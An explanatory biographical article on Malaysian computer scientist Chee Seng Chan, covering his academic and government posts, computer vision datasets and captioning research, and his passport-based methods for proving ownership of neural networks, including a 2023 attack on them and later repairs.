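# Chee Seng Chan: career, research and role in Malaysian AI

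## Who is Chee Seng Chan, and what posts has he held?

Chee Seng Chan is a professor of computer science at Universiti Malaya in Kuala Lumpur, where he heads the AI research group of the Faculty of Computer Science and Information Technology. Chan is his family name, and Malaysian sources often write his name as Chan Chee Seng. He began in computer vision and still works in it. His reputation also rests on research he began in 2019 into how the owner of a trained AI model can prove that it is theirs. *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (2019), which he wrote with Lixin Fan and Kam Woh Ng, describes "passports", secret data that a network needs to work well, so that holding the data is evidence of ownership. He also led the university's side of ILMU, the Malaysian language model (a program that produces text) that YTL AI Labs launched with Universiti Malaya in August 2025.

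Computer vision is the branch of computer science concerned with extracting information from pictures and video, such as which objects a photograph contains or whether a person in a recording is walking or falling. A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour at each point. Most computer vision now relies on neural networks, which pass these numbers through a series of layers, each made up of many small units. A unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ multiplies each input by a separate number w, adds up the results and a further number b, and applies a simple function f to the total, giving f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The function might replace any negative total with zero. The numbers w and b are the network's weights.

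The weights usually start out random and are then set by training, not by hand. A training program feeds the network an example, measures the error in its output, works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower that error, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over a great many examples. Two networks with the same layout can do quite different jobs if their weights differ, and anyone who copies both the file of weights and the layout has in practice copied the model.

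### Education and early career

According to his one-page *Curriculum Vitae* from Universiti Malaya, Chan received a bachelor's degree in electronics engineering from Multimedia University in Malaysia in 2003. He then went to the University of Portsmouth in England, where he completed a master's degree in communication systems engineering in 2004 and a PhD in computer science in 2008. At Portsmouth he researched how computers can recognise human movement, the subject of *Recognition of human motion from qualitative normalised templates*, a journal article he wrote with Honghai Liu and David J. Brown. The CV does not list his thesis title or supervisors. He also held a research appointment at Portsmouth's Institute of Industrial Research.

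By September 2009 he was back in Malaysia, at the Centre for Multimodal Signal Processing in Technology Park Malaysia, Kuala Lumpur. That affiliation comes from *Chan Chee Seng, PhD, MIET, MIEEE* (2009), the notice for his talk on visual surveillance at MIMOS, the national research centre for information technology, in the same park. Chan planned to discuss research directions that included describing people's behaviour in ordinary language. This is close to image captioning (having a program describe a picture in a sentence), which he later took up.

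He moved to Universiti Malaya within the next two years or so. The university's CVs leave out the date, but Chan's older page on the faculty's website, *Chee Seng Chan*, lists members of his research group from 2011 onwards. He was then a senior lecturer in the Department of Artificial Intelligence and belonged to its Center of Image and Signal Processing. His stated interests were computer vision and fuzzy set theory, a branch of mathematics in which something can partly belong to a category, so a movement can count as mostly walking and partly running.

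The latest papers on that page date from about 2017. The August 2018 revision of *Improved ArtGAN for Conditional Synthesis of Natural Image and Artwork* (2017), a paper on image generation, includes a biography that already describes him as an associate professor. He was a full professor by 2023, when he, Fan and Qiang Yang published *Digital Watermarking for Machine Learning Model*, an edited book on marking machine learning models as property. The bookseller Schweitzer Online reproduces the editors' biographies on its page for the book. He therefore held the three ranks within roughly six years, and he also began to hold administrative posts in that period.

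### University and government posts

The dates in this table come from the longer version of Universiti Malaya's *Curriculum Vitae*.

| Post | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Head, Department of Artificial Intelligence | 1 August 2017 | 6 October 2019 |
| Deputy dean, research and development | 7 October 2019 | 15 November 2020 |
| Undersecretary, Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation | 16 November 2020 | 15 November 2022 |
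| Dean, Faculty of Computer Science and Information Technology | 6 March 2024 | 10 November 2024 |

Chan held the first three posts with no gaps between them. He was head of department for a full two-year term and the first two months of another before becoming deputy dean. The passport paper came out in September 2019, a few weeks before that change, and he, Fan and Ng published it in December at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

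The ministry post was a secondment, in which the university lent him to the government for a fixed period. An undersecretary in a Malaysian ministry is a civil servant who runs a division, not a junior minister, as the title may suggest to British readers. The one-page CV gives his rank as a senior civil-service grade. English versions of the division's name vary; the longer CV lists it as "Strategic Data and Technology Foresight". Technology foresight is the study of which technologies are likely to matter to a country over the coming years, so that its government can plan research spending and rules. In its profile *Chee Seng Chan*, VinUniversity in Vietnam credits him with contributions to national work on data governance and technology planning, but it names no particular policy or programme, so the profile gives little indication of what he achieved there.

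For most of 2021, Chan had a second government role, leading the "PICC Unit" of the COVID-19 Immunisation Task Force, which ran Malaysia's vaccination programme. Universiti Malaya dates his service from 3 February to 4 December. The science minister at the time, Khairy Jamaluddin, coordinated the programme, which began that February. That probably explains how an official from the science ministry came to join the task force. The longer CV lists the work under social responsibility activities, separately from his employment, and does not expand the abbreviation or describe the unit's duties.

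In 2021 he also co-authored two papers on automated systems for monitoring COVID-19 patients, both from projects with medical researchers. One studied how usable such a system was in primary care. Neither CV connects these projects with the task force.

Chan returned to the university when the secondment ended in November 2022. Sixteen months later he became dean of the faculty, a post he held for eight months. Norisma Idris, a member of the AI research group he heads, was dean by September 2025, when she spoke for the university at a technology forum in Nanning, China (Hashim and Idris, 2025, *Building Bridges through AI*, in the faculty newsletter).

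### Honours and grants

In 2013 Chan received the Hitachi Research Fellowship, which supports research and is awarded by the foundation of the Japanese company Hitachi. In 2015 he joined the Young Scientists Network of the Academy of Sciences Malaysia, the national academy. This is a membership for researchers at an earlier stage of their careers, although some of his biographies call it an award. In 2022 the academy named him one of its Top Research Scientists Malaysia, a title for established researchers with a strong record.

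The most recent award is the 2024 Malaysia Scopus Research Excellence Award, in the category for research innovations. Scopus is a large database of academic publications run by the publisher Elsevier. The list of awards in the longer CV stops at 2022. It includes three honours from his employer: certificates of excellent service in 2014 and 2019, and an Excellence Service Award in 2017.

According to both of his CVs, Chan has secured more than RM3 million (ringgit) in research funding as principal investigator, the researcher who holds a grant and is responsible for it. The one-page CV also gives a total of more than RM6.64 million in research grants, without explaining the difference. The figures could both be right, since the larger one may include projects that Chan took part in but somebody else led, and "more than RM3 million" is only a lower limit. The smaller figure is safer to quote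 for money he raised himself.

The counts of his publications differ more widely. His one-page CV gives 188 under "Total Journal Publication". *Chee Seng Chan*, his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, listed 74 journal articles and 81 conference papers by the end of 2025. Dblp does not cover every field in which he has published; for example, he has co-written papers on materials for light-emitting diodes. However, his longer CV also lists only 69 journal articles. The 188 most likely includes other kinds of publication.

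### Professional roles

Alongside his academic work, Chan has been a Chartered Engineer with the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a professional body based in Britain, since 2015. He registered as a Professional Engineer with the Board of Engineers Malaysia in 2022, hence the "Ir." in his Malaysian title. In 2023 he became an ASEAN Chartered Professional Engineer, a qualification for engineers across Southeast Asia.

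He joined the IEEE, the international institute of electrical and electronics engineers, as a student in 2005, became a full member in 2009 and a senior member in 2014. The longer CV lists him as a "member" since 2014, but that is the year he became a senior member. In 2015 he was the founding chair of the Malaysia chapter of the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society. Computational intelligence includes neural networks and fuzzy systems, so the society fitted his research at the time. He also gave a tutorial at FUZZ-IEEE, a conference on fuzzy systems, about what researchers in computational intelligence might contribute to computer vision. The Malaysia chapter's chair in 2023 was Hoo Wai Lam, according to the society's *IEEE CIS DLP Post-Mortem Report (Malaysia Chapter)* (2023). Hoo had been a member of Chan's research group from 2011 to 2016.

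According to the one-page CV, he also sits on the governing board of the International Association for Pattern Recognition, a federation of national societies whose members work on computer methods for finding patterns in images and other data. He is an associate editor of the journals *Pattern Recognition* and *IEEE Transactions on Circuits and Systems for Video Technology*. An associate editor typically chooses the reviewers for a submitted paper and recommends whether the journal should accept it.

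Chan has organised conferences since 2013, when he was general chair of IEEE Visual Communications and Image Processing (VCIP). He was organising chair of the Asian Conference on Pattern Recognition in 2015 and general chair of the IEEE workshop on multimedia signal processing in 2019. He and six colleagues edited the proceedings of a robotics conference held in Kuala Lumpur in November 2020, ten days before he left for the ministry. The latest conference was ACM Multimedia Asia, which covers research on images, video, sound and combinations of them, and met in Kuala Lumpur from 9 to 12 December 2025. VinUni lists it among the conferences in which he had a leading role, and dblp lists him as one of eight editors of both the main proceedings and the workshop volume.

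### Current posts

Chan's main post is still his professorship at Universiti Malaya. According to the faculty's page, last updated in November 2025, he also heads the university's *Research Group-AI*, a group of fourteen academics. Their fields range from robotics and medical AI to natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. One of the fourteen, Lim Chee Kau, was on Chan's own team from 2011 to 2014. Heading the group is separate from Chan's earlier post as head of the Department of Artificial Intelligence, which he gave up in 2019.

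He is also an affiliate faculty member at VinUniversity's College of Engineering and Computer Science, a secondary appointment that professors hold alongside a main job elsewhere. VinUni describes the purpose of these posts as joint research, mentoring graduate students and longer-term partnerships between institutions. The interests on his profile there are very different from his earlier interest in fuzzy sets. They include trustworthy AI, testing large models in languages with little training data, and machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of chosen data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch.

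## What has he contributed to computer vision?

In computer vision, Chan first worked on recognising what people in videos are doing, then on describing pictures in sentences, and later on generating and editing pictures. He and his students also built three collections of labelled photographs that other groups use to test their systems. These collections have remained more useful than most of the models he published before 2023, which newer methods have overtaken.

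### Describing human movement

At Portsmouth, Chan worked with Honghai Liu and David Brown on recognising actions from video. A program can estimate a person's joint angles in each frame, but the estimates are noisy and people walk differently. With a sharp rule, such as "the knee is bent if it flexes by more than 40 degrees", an error of one degree can change the answer.

Fuzzy sets soften this kind of boundary by allowing partial membership, on a scale from 0 to 1. A knee flexed by 40 degrees might have a membership of 0.6 in "slightly bent" and 0.4 in "strongly bent". A small measurement error changes these numbers only slightly.

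Qualitative normalised templates describe human actions using the positions of the upper and lower limbs. The method treats the body as a chain of rigid links, like a robot arm, and describes the position of each link with a few overlapping fuzzy ranges instead of exact coordinates. Normalising puts the measurements on a common scale, so tall and short people in the same pose get similar descriptions. A series of these descriptions over time forms the template for an action, which the program can compare with a new video.

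Chan and Liu developed this further in a 2009 journal paper, *Fuzzy Qualitative Human Motion Analysis*. According to Chan's older homepage, they also made the data coarser to reduce the computation needed by the particle filter, a tracking method that maintains many guesses about where the body is. They tested the system on two public video datasets, KTH and Weizmann. KTH shows 25 people performing six actions, such as jogging and boxing, and Weizmann shows nine people performing ten. Nearly all the clips have one person against a plain background, so good results on them are weak evidence that the system would work on a crowded street. Neural networks trained on much larger video collections have since replaced hand-designed descriptions of this kind.

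After Chan returned to Malaysia, Paolo Remagnino became one of his most regular collaborators. They worked on tracking people who move abruptly, finding unusual areas in crowds, and identifying plants from photographs. The plant research used neural networks that learned their own features. In a 2017 paper with Sue Han Lee and Simon Mayo, they examined which leaf features such a network learns.

Chan and Remagnino also joined a medical project on the early detection of oral cancer, with Sok Ching Cheong, Sarah Barman and others. Its D'OraCa system (2021) classifies photographs of lesions, using landmarks on the mouth to guide the network. The D'OraCa paper won a Best Student Paper award at a British conference on medical imaging, according to VinUni. In 2023 the team published a paper on the tools it used to collect and label images of oral lesions from several sources.

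### Datasets for curved text and dark scenes

Reading text in a photograph involves finding the text and then recognising the letters. Early test collections contained mostly straight lines of text, with rectangles marking their positions. Rectangles work badly for curved text, such as a round logo or an arched shop sign, because they also take in a lot of background.

CUTE80 (2014), by Anhar Risnumawan, Palaiahnakote Shivakumara, Chan and Chew Lim Tan, is a set of 80 photographs chosen for their curved text. It is far too small to train a modern network, but papers on text recognition still commonly report scores on words cropped from it. With so few words, a handful of mistakes can noticeably change a system's score.

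Chee Kheng Ch'ng and Chan followed it with Total-Text in 2017. Total-Text has 1,555 photographs, enough for training as well as testing. They contain horizontal, slanted and curved text, and each word is marked with a polygon that follows its outline. In 2019 the images became part of ArT, a dataset of 10,166 images for a competition that Chan helped to organise. ArT is the better choice for training, but researchers still use Total-Text to compare new text detectors with earlier ones.

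Exclusively Dark (2019), by Yuen Peng Loh and Chan, is a dataset of 7,363 low-light photographs, sorted into ten lighting conditions, with boxes around objects from 12 classes such as people, cars and dogs. Low-light pictures made up less than 2% of the large collections that researchers used for object detection, so a detector could score well on those collections and still fail at night. Exclusively Dark remains a common test for detectors meant to work in the dark.

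Chan later worked with Christopher Zach, Che-Tsung Lin and Chun Chet Ng to combine the two subjects. The publication lists of Universiti Malaya and VinUni include a 2022 paper on brightening very dark images to make the text in them readable, and a fuller study from 2025. In 2024, the same collaborators also published a dataset of text printed on computer chips.

### From phrases to captions

Image captioning combines computer vision with language. Many captioning systems of the mid-2010s used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that produces one word at a time while keeping information about the earlier ones. These systems treated a sentence as a flat sequence of words.

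In *phi-LSTM*, Tan and Chan (2016) divided image captioning into two levels. The lower level generates noun phrases for the main things in the picture, such as "a motorcyclist" and "the street". The upper level generates the sentence and treats each finished phrase as a single word. They reasoned that the network needs to retain little of the rest of the sentence while completing a phrase.

The model's results on Flickr8k and Flickr30k, two collections of captioned photographs, were better than or close to the best at the time. The longer *Phrase-based Image Captioning with Hierarchical LSTM Model* (2017) compared it with a similar model trained on sentences that weren't divided into phrases. The phrase-based captions were more accurate, used a wider range of words, and less often repeated sentences from the training data. Transformers, networks that can consider all the earlier words at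 once, have since replaced LSTMs in most captioning systems.

### Making captioning models smaller

Another of Chan's students, Jia Huei Tan, worked on making captioning models smaller, which matters for phones and other small devices. Much of a typical model's size came from two tables with a row for every word in its vocabulary. One converted the previous word into numbers that the network could process, and the other helped score each candidate for the next word.

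In *COMIC*, Tan, Chan and Chuah (2019) started from a captioning model with a vocabulary of 9,962 words. Its two tables stored 256 and 512 numbers per word, which made up about 7.7 million of the 12.2 million weights in the whole captioning part.

COMIC shrinks the tables by writing each word's index as a short series of digits. If i is the index and v is the base, two digits are enough for up to v² words:

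first digit = ⌊i/v⌋, second digit = i mod v

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod" gives the remainder after division. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words in base 256, two digits are enough, since 256² is 65,536. Word number 5,000 becomes the pair (19, 136), because 19 × 256 + 136 = 5,000. The tables now need 258 rows instead of 10,000, one for each of the 256 possible digits and two for the markers that start and end a caption. This reduces the number of weights from 7.68 million to about 198,000.

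The network produces the digits one after another, and a simple calculation turns each pair back into a word. Using two digits per word makes the sequence about twice as long. The digits also have no meaning individually. For example, words 5,000 and 5,001 share the digit 19 even if they are otherwise unrelated. The network has to learn from context which pairs make sense.

The final COMIC model in base 256 had 4.0 million weights, a third as many as the original model. The main measure of caption quality was CIDEr, which scores how closely a caption agrees with several human captions of the same picture and gives more credit for distinctive wording. On the standard MS-COCO photographs, COMIC scored 88.1 and the original model 88.5, on the scale that later papers use. An ordinary model cut down to 3.9 million weights scored 83.9, or 85.5 with a more elaborate form of attention, the mechanism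 that selects which parts of the picture to use for each word.

This comparison understates how much the digits lower the score, because COMIC also had improved attention. When Tan and colleagues gave the same improvements to a model with an ordinary vocabulary, it scored 92.7, against 87.1 for a version with digits in base 128. A fairer estimate is that the digits lower the score by about 6%, while reducing the number of weights from 9.2 million to 3.5 million. On a set of Instagram posts with a vocabulary of 25,598 words, COMIC used a sixth of the weights and did better on some measures, but its CIDEr score was about a tenth lower.

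The group's next method removes weights from a model while it trains. Tan, Chan and Chuah (2021), in *End-to-End Supermask Pruning*, gave every weight a gate, which is a trainable number that sets the probability of keeping that weight. At each training step the program randomly switches weights on or off according to these probabilities. It minimises the usual captioning error plus a penalty proportional to

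α × |target share removed − actual share removed|

The factor α rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the network can learn the task before the pressure to shrink becomes strong. At the end, the program permanently deletes every weight whose probability of being kept is below one half.

Tan and his co-authors tried this on two larger captioning models, Up-Down and the Object Relation Transformer. Both could lose 95% of their weights and still match the full versions. Removing 99.1% lowered their scores by 3.5 and 5.4 CIDEr points respectively. The smallest files were 8.7 and 14.5 megabytes, compared with more than 200 for each original, partly because they stored every number with less precision. These sizes leave out the separate network that processes the picture, so a complete captioning program would be larger.

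In *ACORT*, Tan, Tan and colleagues (2022) used the digits again, this time in base 768, with the Object Relation Transformer. They also shared one set of weights across several layers and reused weights within the attention calculation. The table compares the main results after a final stage of training that directly rewards better captions. The weight counts again exclude the picture network.

| Model | Year | Weights (millions) | CIDEr on MS-COCO |
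|---|---|---|---|
| Object Relation Transformer, full size | 2019 | 55.4 | 128.3 |
| COMIC, improved version | 2019 | 4.3 | 105.0 |
| Object Relation Transformer, 95% removed | 2021 | 2.9 | 129.4 |
| Object Relation Transformer, 99.1% removed | 2021 | 0.6 | 124.3 |
| ACORT, largest | 2022 | 15.0 | 127.8 |
| ACORT, smallest | 2022 | 2.6 | 126.0 |

COMIC's lower score comes largely from its older design and weaker image features. Pruning did slightly better than ACORT at a similar number of weights, but a pruned network needs special software to run faster, whereas ACORT stores its weights in ordinary full tables. Even so, the largest ACORT model wrote captions at 0.8 times the speed of the original because its sequences were longer, while the smallest ran at 1.2 times the original's speed.

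Later models have passed these scores. VinVL, which has 260 million trainable weights, scores 140.4 in a comparison in *SuperCap* (2025). Researchers have also changed how they build lightweight captioners. *RACap* (2025) connects two existing networks, CLIP for pictures and GPT-2 for text, leaves both unchanged and trains only the small parts between them. This saves training time but does not achieve Tan's aim of making the whole program small. *AC-Lite* (2025), a small captioning model for the Indian language Assamese, cites Tan's papers on COMIC and ACORT.

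### Generating pictures of people doing things

Chan's early work on image generation used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which an image generator trains against a second network that learns to distinguish its output from real images. Chan, Wei Ren Tan, Hernan Aguirre and Kiyoshi Tanaka trained ArtGAN (2017) on about 80,000 artworks from the WikiArt website. Users could choose a category for the picture, such as a style or genre. During training, the second network also checked whether each picture fitted its category, and the generator learned from the result. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps, have since overtaken GANs in image quality.

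His recent work in this area uses diffusion models, and its lead author is Jiun Tian Hoe of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Given a text prompt for a person feeding a cat, an image generator may draw both without showing any feeding. *InteractDiffusion* (Hoe, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), presented at the CVPR conference in 2024, lets the user specify the action separately. The user provides a triplet of person, action and object, such as (person, feeding, cat), with one box showing where the person should be and another for the object.

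The program works out a third box for the action. It sorts the left and right edges of the two boxes and takes the middle two values, then does the same with the top and bottom edges. If the person stands to the left of the cat, the action box covers the gap between them. The program then turns the triplet into three tokens, which are lists of numbers that the image model can process. Each token includes a label for its role and another for the interaction it belongs to, so one person's action is not given to another person in the same scene. New layers feed these tokens into Stable Diffusion, whose own weights stay fixed.

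To test this, the researchers generated images from the labels of real photographs and ran an interaction detector on the generated images. InteractDiffusion scored 29.5, while GLIGEN, which controls only where objects go, scored 25.2 after training on the same photographs. The real photographs scored 29.9. But with a stronger detector, InteractDiffusion scored 31.6 and the real photographs 37.2, so the weaker detector had missed some of the faults in the generated images.

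*OneHOI* (Hoe, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to editing existing pictures. Given a photograph of someone holding a skateboard and the triplet (person, ride, skateboard), the model has to change the pose while keeping the person and the board recognisable. The boxes are now optional. The person and object tokens can exchange information only through the action token, which forces the model to take the action into account.

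The main editing test used 100 requested changes, with ten images for each. A detector checked whether the new interaction was present, and a second score combined that result with how well the person and object kept their appearance.

| Model | Requested interaction present | Combined with preserved appearance |
|---|---|---|
| OneHOI | 59.6% | 0.638 |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 53.0% | 0.623 |
| InteractEdit | 51.4% | 0.573 |
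| Qwen Image Edit | 46.0% | 0.580 |

InteractEdit is an earlier model by Hoe, Chan and others. The Nano Banana version was Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, and Google has since released newer image models. The test may also be biased towards images that suit its detector. OneHOI was trained to edit partly on 44,117 pairs of images, and the researchers had kept only pairs that passed a check by the same detector that later scored the results.

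A study with 26 people gives some independent support for OneHOI. The participants made 450 comparisons between anonymous pairs of edited images. They found OneHOI's interactions more physically plausible than Qwen Image Edit's 58.2% of the time, and Qwen's more plausible 8.2% of the time. For overall quality, they preferred OneHOI in 50.4% of cases and saw no difference in 21.6%.

The gain was much smaller for generating new pictures. OneHOI produced the right interaction in the right place 45.3% of the time, compared with 45.1% for InteractDiffusion, although OneHOI's pictures scored better for visual quality. Changing two or three interactions at once was harder still. Hoe and colleagues built a separate test of 200 such edits, on which the detector found the requested interactions only 32.9% of the time. They had no other model to compare with OneHOI on that task.

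## How do his methods for proving ownership and removing data work, and do they hold up?

A trained model can be copied almost as easily as any other file, even though building it takes data, expertise and a lot of computing time. Since 2019 Chan has worked with Lixin Fan, of the Chinese online bank WeBank, on ways for owners to prove that a copied model is theirs. Their main method, the passport, withstood their own forgery attempts, but researchers in Macau defeated it in 2023. Other groups have since repaired part of the weakness. Chan and Fan have also worked on removing data from models that several organisations train together.

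### Why watermarks were not enough

Before passports, owners marked their models in two main ways. Some hid a string of bits in the weights and read it out with a secret key. Others trained the model to give odd answers to a secret "trigger set" of inputs, such as labelling a particular photograph of a cat as an aeroplane. Many of these watermarks survived moderate changes to the model, including fine-tuning (further training on a new task).

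An ambiguity attack leaves the owner's watermark in place and adds a rival one. The attacker computes a new key or trigger set that fits the stolen model as it stands, then claims to have put it there. In *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, Fan, Kam Woh Ng and Chan attacked one watermark of each kind this way, and their forgeries passed the ownership check every time. Making them took about 50 and 100 seconds, at most 5% of the time needed to train the model, and required none of the original training data.

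According to the three researchers, the weakness arises because a watermarked model works equally well whichever mark someone presents, so its accuracy does not show which claim is false.

### How a passport works

With a passport, the model's accuracy depends on the secret. Many image networks contain normalisation layers, which bring the numbers passing through the network into a similar range, multiply them by a scale γ and add a shift β. Training normally sets γ and β directly. A passport layer instead calculates them from the weights W of the layer before it and two pieces of secret data, Pγ and Pβ:

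γ = Avg(W ∗ Pγ)

β = Avg(W ∗ Pβ)

output = γx + β

Here x is the value the same weights produce from the picture. The symbol ∗ means convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across the data, multiplying and adding at each position. "Avg" averages the results.

Suppose a layer has one weight, 0.5. A true passport value of 4 gives a scale of 0.5 × 4 = 2, while a false value of −1 gives a scale of −0.5. If x is 3 and the shift is zero, the output is 6 with the true passport and −1.5 with the false one. These networks usually replace negative numbers with zero at the next step, so the false passport's output would become zero. An attacker can't freely change the weight to suit a false passport, because the network also uses that weight to process the picture.

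The passport can be random numbers or come from images. *Digital Passport*, a May 2019 preprint, states that random patterns are very hard to guess, but images are easier to link to a person or company. For their main experiments, Fan, Ng and Chan fed 20 images through a trained network and, for each passport layer, used the internal signals from one image chosen at random. With three such layers there are only 20³ = 8,000 combinations, so the owner has to keep the images secret too.

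The scales also carry a signature. Each positive scale stands for 1 and each negative scale for 0, and eight of them spell one letter in the standard ASCII code. For example, the signs − + + + − + − − give 01110100, the code for "t". During training, the program adds a penalty for each scale:

max(0.1 − γb, 0)

The target b is +1 or −1. If it is +1, a scale of 0.3 brings no penalty, while a scale of −0.2 brings a penalty of 0.3. Once set, the signs rarely change during further training. According to the researchers, this is because a scale has to pass through zero to change sign, and near zero its part of the network produces almost no output, so training does little to push it across.

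### Three ways to use it

The 2019 paper sets out three schemes, which differ in who holds the passport.

| Scheme | Who needs the passport | How the owner checks a suspect model | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every user, whenever the model runs | Runs it with the passport | 15–30% |
| 2 | Only the owner | Gets access to the weights and adds the passport layers | 100–125% |
| 3 | Only the owner | Tries a trigger set remotely, then checks as in scheme 2 | 100–150% |

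Scheme 1 can stop a thief who has the weights but no passport from using the model. But it makes the model run about 10% slower, and every customer has to keep the passport safe. In the other two schemes, the network learns to work both with the passport and with ordinary scales, and customers receive the ordinary version. A thief can use that version too, so the passport provides evidence of ownership but doesn't prevent use.

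The trigger set in scheme 3 lets an owner test a model offered online without seeing its weights. It is only a first check, because fine-tuning weakens it badly. After fine-tuning for other tasks, the test models gave the arranged answers to 5% to 79% of the trigger images, down from 100%, but the signatures in the scales remained almost perfectly readable.

### Results with real and forged passports

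The researchers tested two well-known image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are collections of tiny photographs in 10 and 100 categories. The table shows the percentage of pictures classified correctly. The figures for the real passport are from scheme 1.

| Network and photographs | No protection | Real passport | Random forgery | Best forgery using the training data |
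|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.1 | 90.9 | about 10 | 84 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.9 | 94.6 | about 10 | 70 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 68.3 | 68.3 | about 1 | 44 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 76.3 | 75.5 | about 1 | 35 |

With a random passport, the networks could only guess. Forgers with the full training data did much better, and AlexNet's 84% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is high enough for a stolen model to be of some use. A forgery fails the check if it loses more accuracy than the check allows. Fan, Ng and Chan set that limit after seeing these results, at 3 percentage points for AlexNet and 20 for ResNet-18. All the forgeries in the table fail by that standard, but the limits were fitted to the attacks the researchers had tried.

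### Image generators, captions and text

Qiang Yang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, the third editor of the 2023 book, co-wrote the 2022 journal version of the passport paper, known as DeepIPR, with Fan, Ng and Chan. Meanwhile, the group had to change its methods considerably to adapt them to other kinds of model.

*Protecting Intellectual Property of Generative Adversarial Networks from Ambiguity Attacks* (Ong, Chan and colleagues, 2021) drops the passport layers for GANs and uses two marks. The first is a logo that appears in the generated picture when the owner supplies a secret input. One of the paper's generators makes pictures from a list of random numbers, most of them close to zero, and the secret input sets five of these to −10. The second is a signature in the signs of the scales.

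The marks had little effect on picture quality. When the researchers tried to overwrite the logo with a new one, its similarity to the original (1 means identical) fell from 0.97 to 0.49 in that generator and to below 0.2 in two others. The signature survived without error, and changing 10% of its signs made the pictures much worse.

The original passport worked poorly on captioning models because it made captions worse for the owner and barely hindered a thief with a forged passport. *Protect, Show, Attend and Tell* (Lim, Chan and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022) tested it on a model that scored 94.3 without protection on CIDEr, a measure of caption quality. The score fell to 84.5 with the real passport and 83.0 with a forged one.

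They moved the secret into the model's hidden state, the record it carries from one word to the next. The new key is a list of +1s and −1s, which the model either adds to the hidden state or multiplies it by. With the right key, the two versions scored 91.4 and 91.6. In the multiplication version, a forged key that matched three quarters of the real one roughly halved the score, and some captions became strings such as "a man and a man and a man".

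Lim and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the whole training method and retrained the model with a new key and signature. Only about 68% of the original signature remained readable, compared with 50% expected by chance. The captions were nearly as good as before. They concluded that owners would have to keep the key and training details secret, which makes the method hard to combine with open release.

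According to the same paper, someone can reorder the units inside a network without changing its output, which scrambles a signature stored in the weights. Lim and colleagues avoided this by putting their signature in the hidden state, but the GAN signatures are in the weights, so they may be vulnerable.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Intellectual Property Rights Protection* (Tan, Wong and Chan, 2022) uses a whole sequence, such as a sentence, as the key for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. At each step the network turns part of the key into a number between 0 and 1 and multiplies the hidden state by it. The real key gives numbers close to 1, which let the information through, while a false key gives smaller ones. If the number were 0.6 at five steps in a row, only about 8% of the original signal would remain, not counting what the network adds along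 the way.

A false key reduces a model's performance much more on some tasks than on others. BLEU, used in the table below, measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation.

| Protected model | Measure | No protection | Real key | False key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French translation | BLEU | 29.3 | 29.2 | 13.6 |
| Recognising handwritten digits (LSTM) | Accuracy | 98.4% | 98.2% | 18.4% |
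| Sorting questions by type (BiLSTM) | Accuracy | 87.9% | 86.2% | 75.8% |
| Sorting questions by type (BiGRU) | Accuracy | 88.5% | 86.8% | 83.8% |

A thief would lose only three percentage points on the last model. Attackers could also train a second key into a stolen network, after which both keys would work. The signature can help settle the resulting dispute, but the three authors left full protection against this attack to future work.

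### The 2023 attack

In *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* (CVPR 2023), Chen, Tian and colleagues showed that an attacker with the model's weights and a tenth of the training data or less could forge passports that worked almost as well as the real one.

| Network and photographs | Passport layers | Real passport | Forged passport |
|---|---|---|---|
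| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 88.9% | 88.2% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 18 | 94.8% | 92.1% |
| ResNet-18, Caltech-101 | 10 | 70.9% | 66.9% |
| ResNet-18, Caltech-256 | 10 | 55.4% | 47.9% |

The paper's summary gives the loss of accuracy as under 2%, but the loss is larger in three of these four cases. Every forgery in the table would still fall within the limits that Fan, Ng and Chan set in 2019.

The attacker doesn't need the owner's data either. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues used 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs that were not used to train the protected model. With their forged passport, the model reached 92.2% accuracy, against 93.1% with the real one, and about 92% of the signs in the forged passport's signature differed from the owner's. The attack also worked on three ordinary watermarking methods.

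This undermines the 2019 paper's central claim that only the real passport keeps the model accurate. An owner and a thief could each present a different passport and signature, and both would pass. They would need other evidence to settle the dispute, such as a dated record of who registered the model first.

### Repairs by other researchers

Most of the later repairs use a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of bits. It is practically impossible to work backwards from the string to the file, and changing the file slightly produces a completely different string. If the signature has to be the hash of the passport, a forger can no longer choose the two separately.

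Cui, Meng and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore used this approach in *Steganographic Passport* (2024). They also hid an image identifying each customer in that customer's copy of the passport, so the owner can license the model to new customers without retraining it.

They then ran the 2023 attack on their own method and on DeepIPR, using two networks and four photo collections. The attacker had stolen the customer version of the model, the owner's passport version and a tenth of the training data. DeepIPR failed in all eight cases. With the new method, average accuracy under a forged passport fell to 57.9% for ResNet-18 and 14.5% for AlexNet, compared with 69.7% and 60.0% for DeepIPR.

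These averages include a weak case, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the forged passport still gave 92.9% accuracy and a perfect signature. Cui and colleagues could reject it only because their method also compares the model's accuracy with and without the passport. They allow a difference of 0.05 percentage points, and the forgery produced a difference of 1.8 points.

They also found in their retest that DeepIPR reduced accuracy sharply when used with batch normalisation, a common way of scaling the numbers inside a network. On CIFAR-100, the customer version of ResNet-18 scored 60.8%, against 76.4% without protection. Fan, Ng and Chan had already warned against using batch normalisation with schemes 2 and 3. With the alternative they recommended, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

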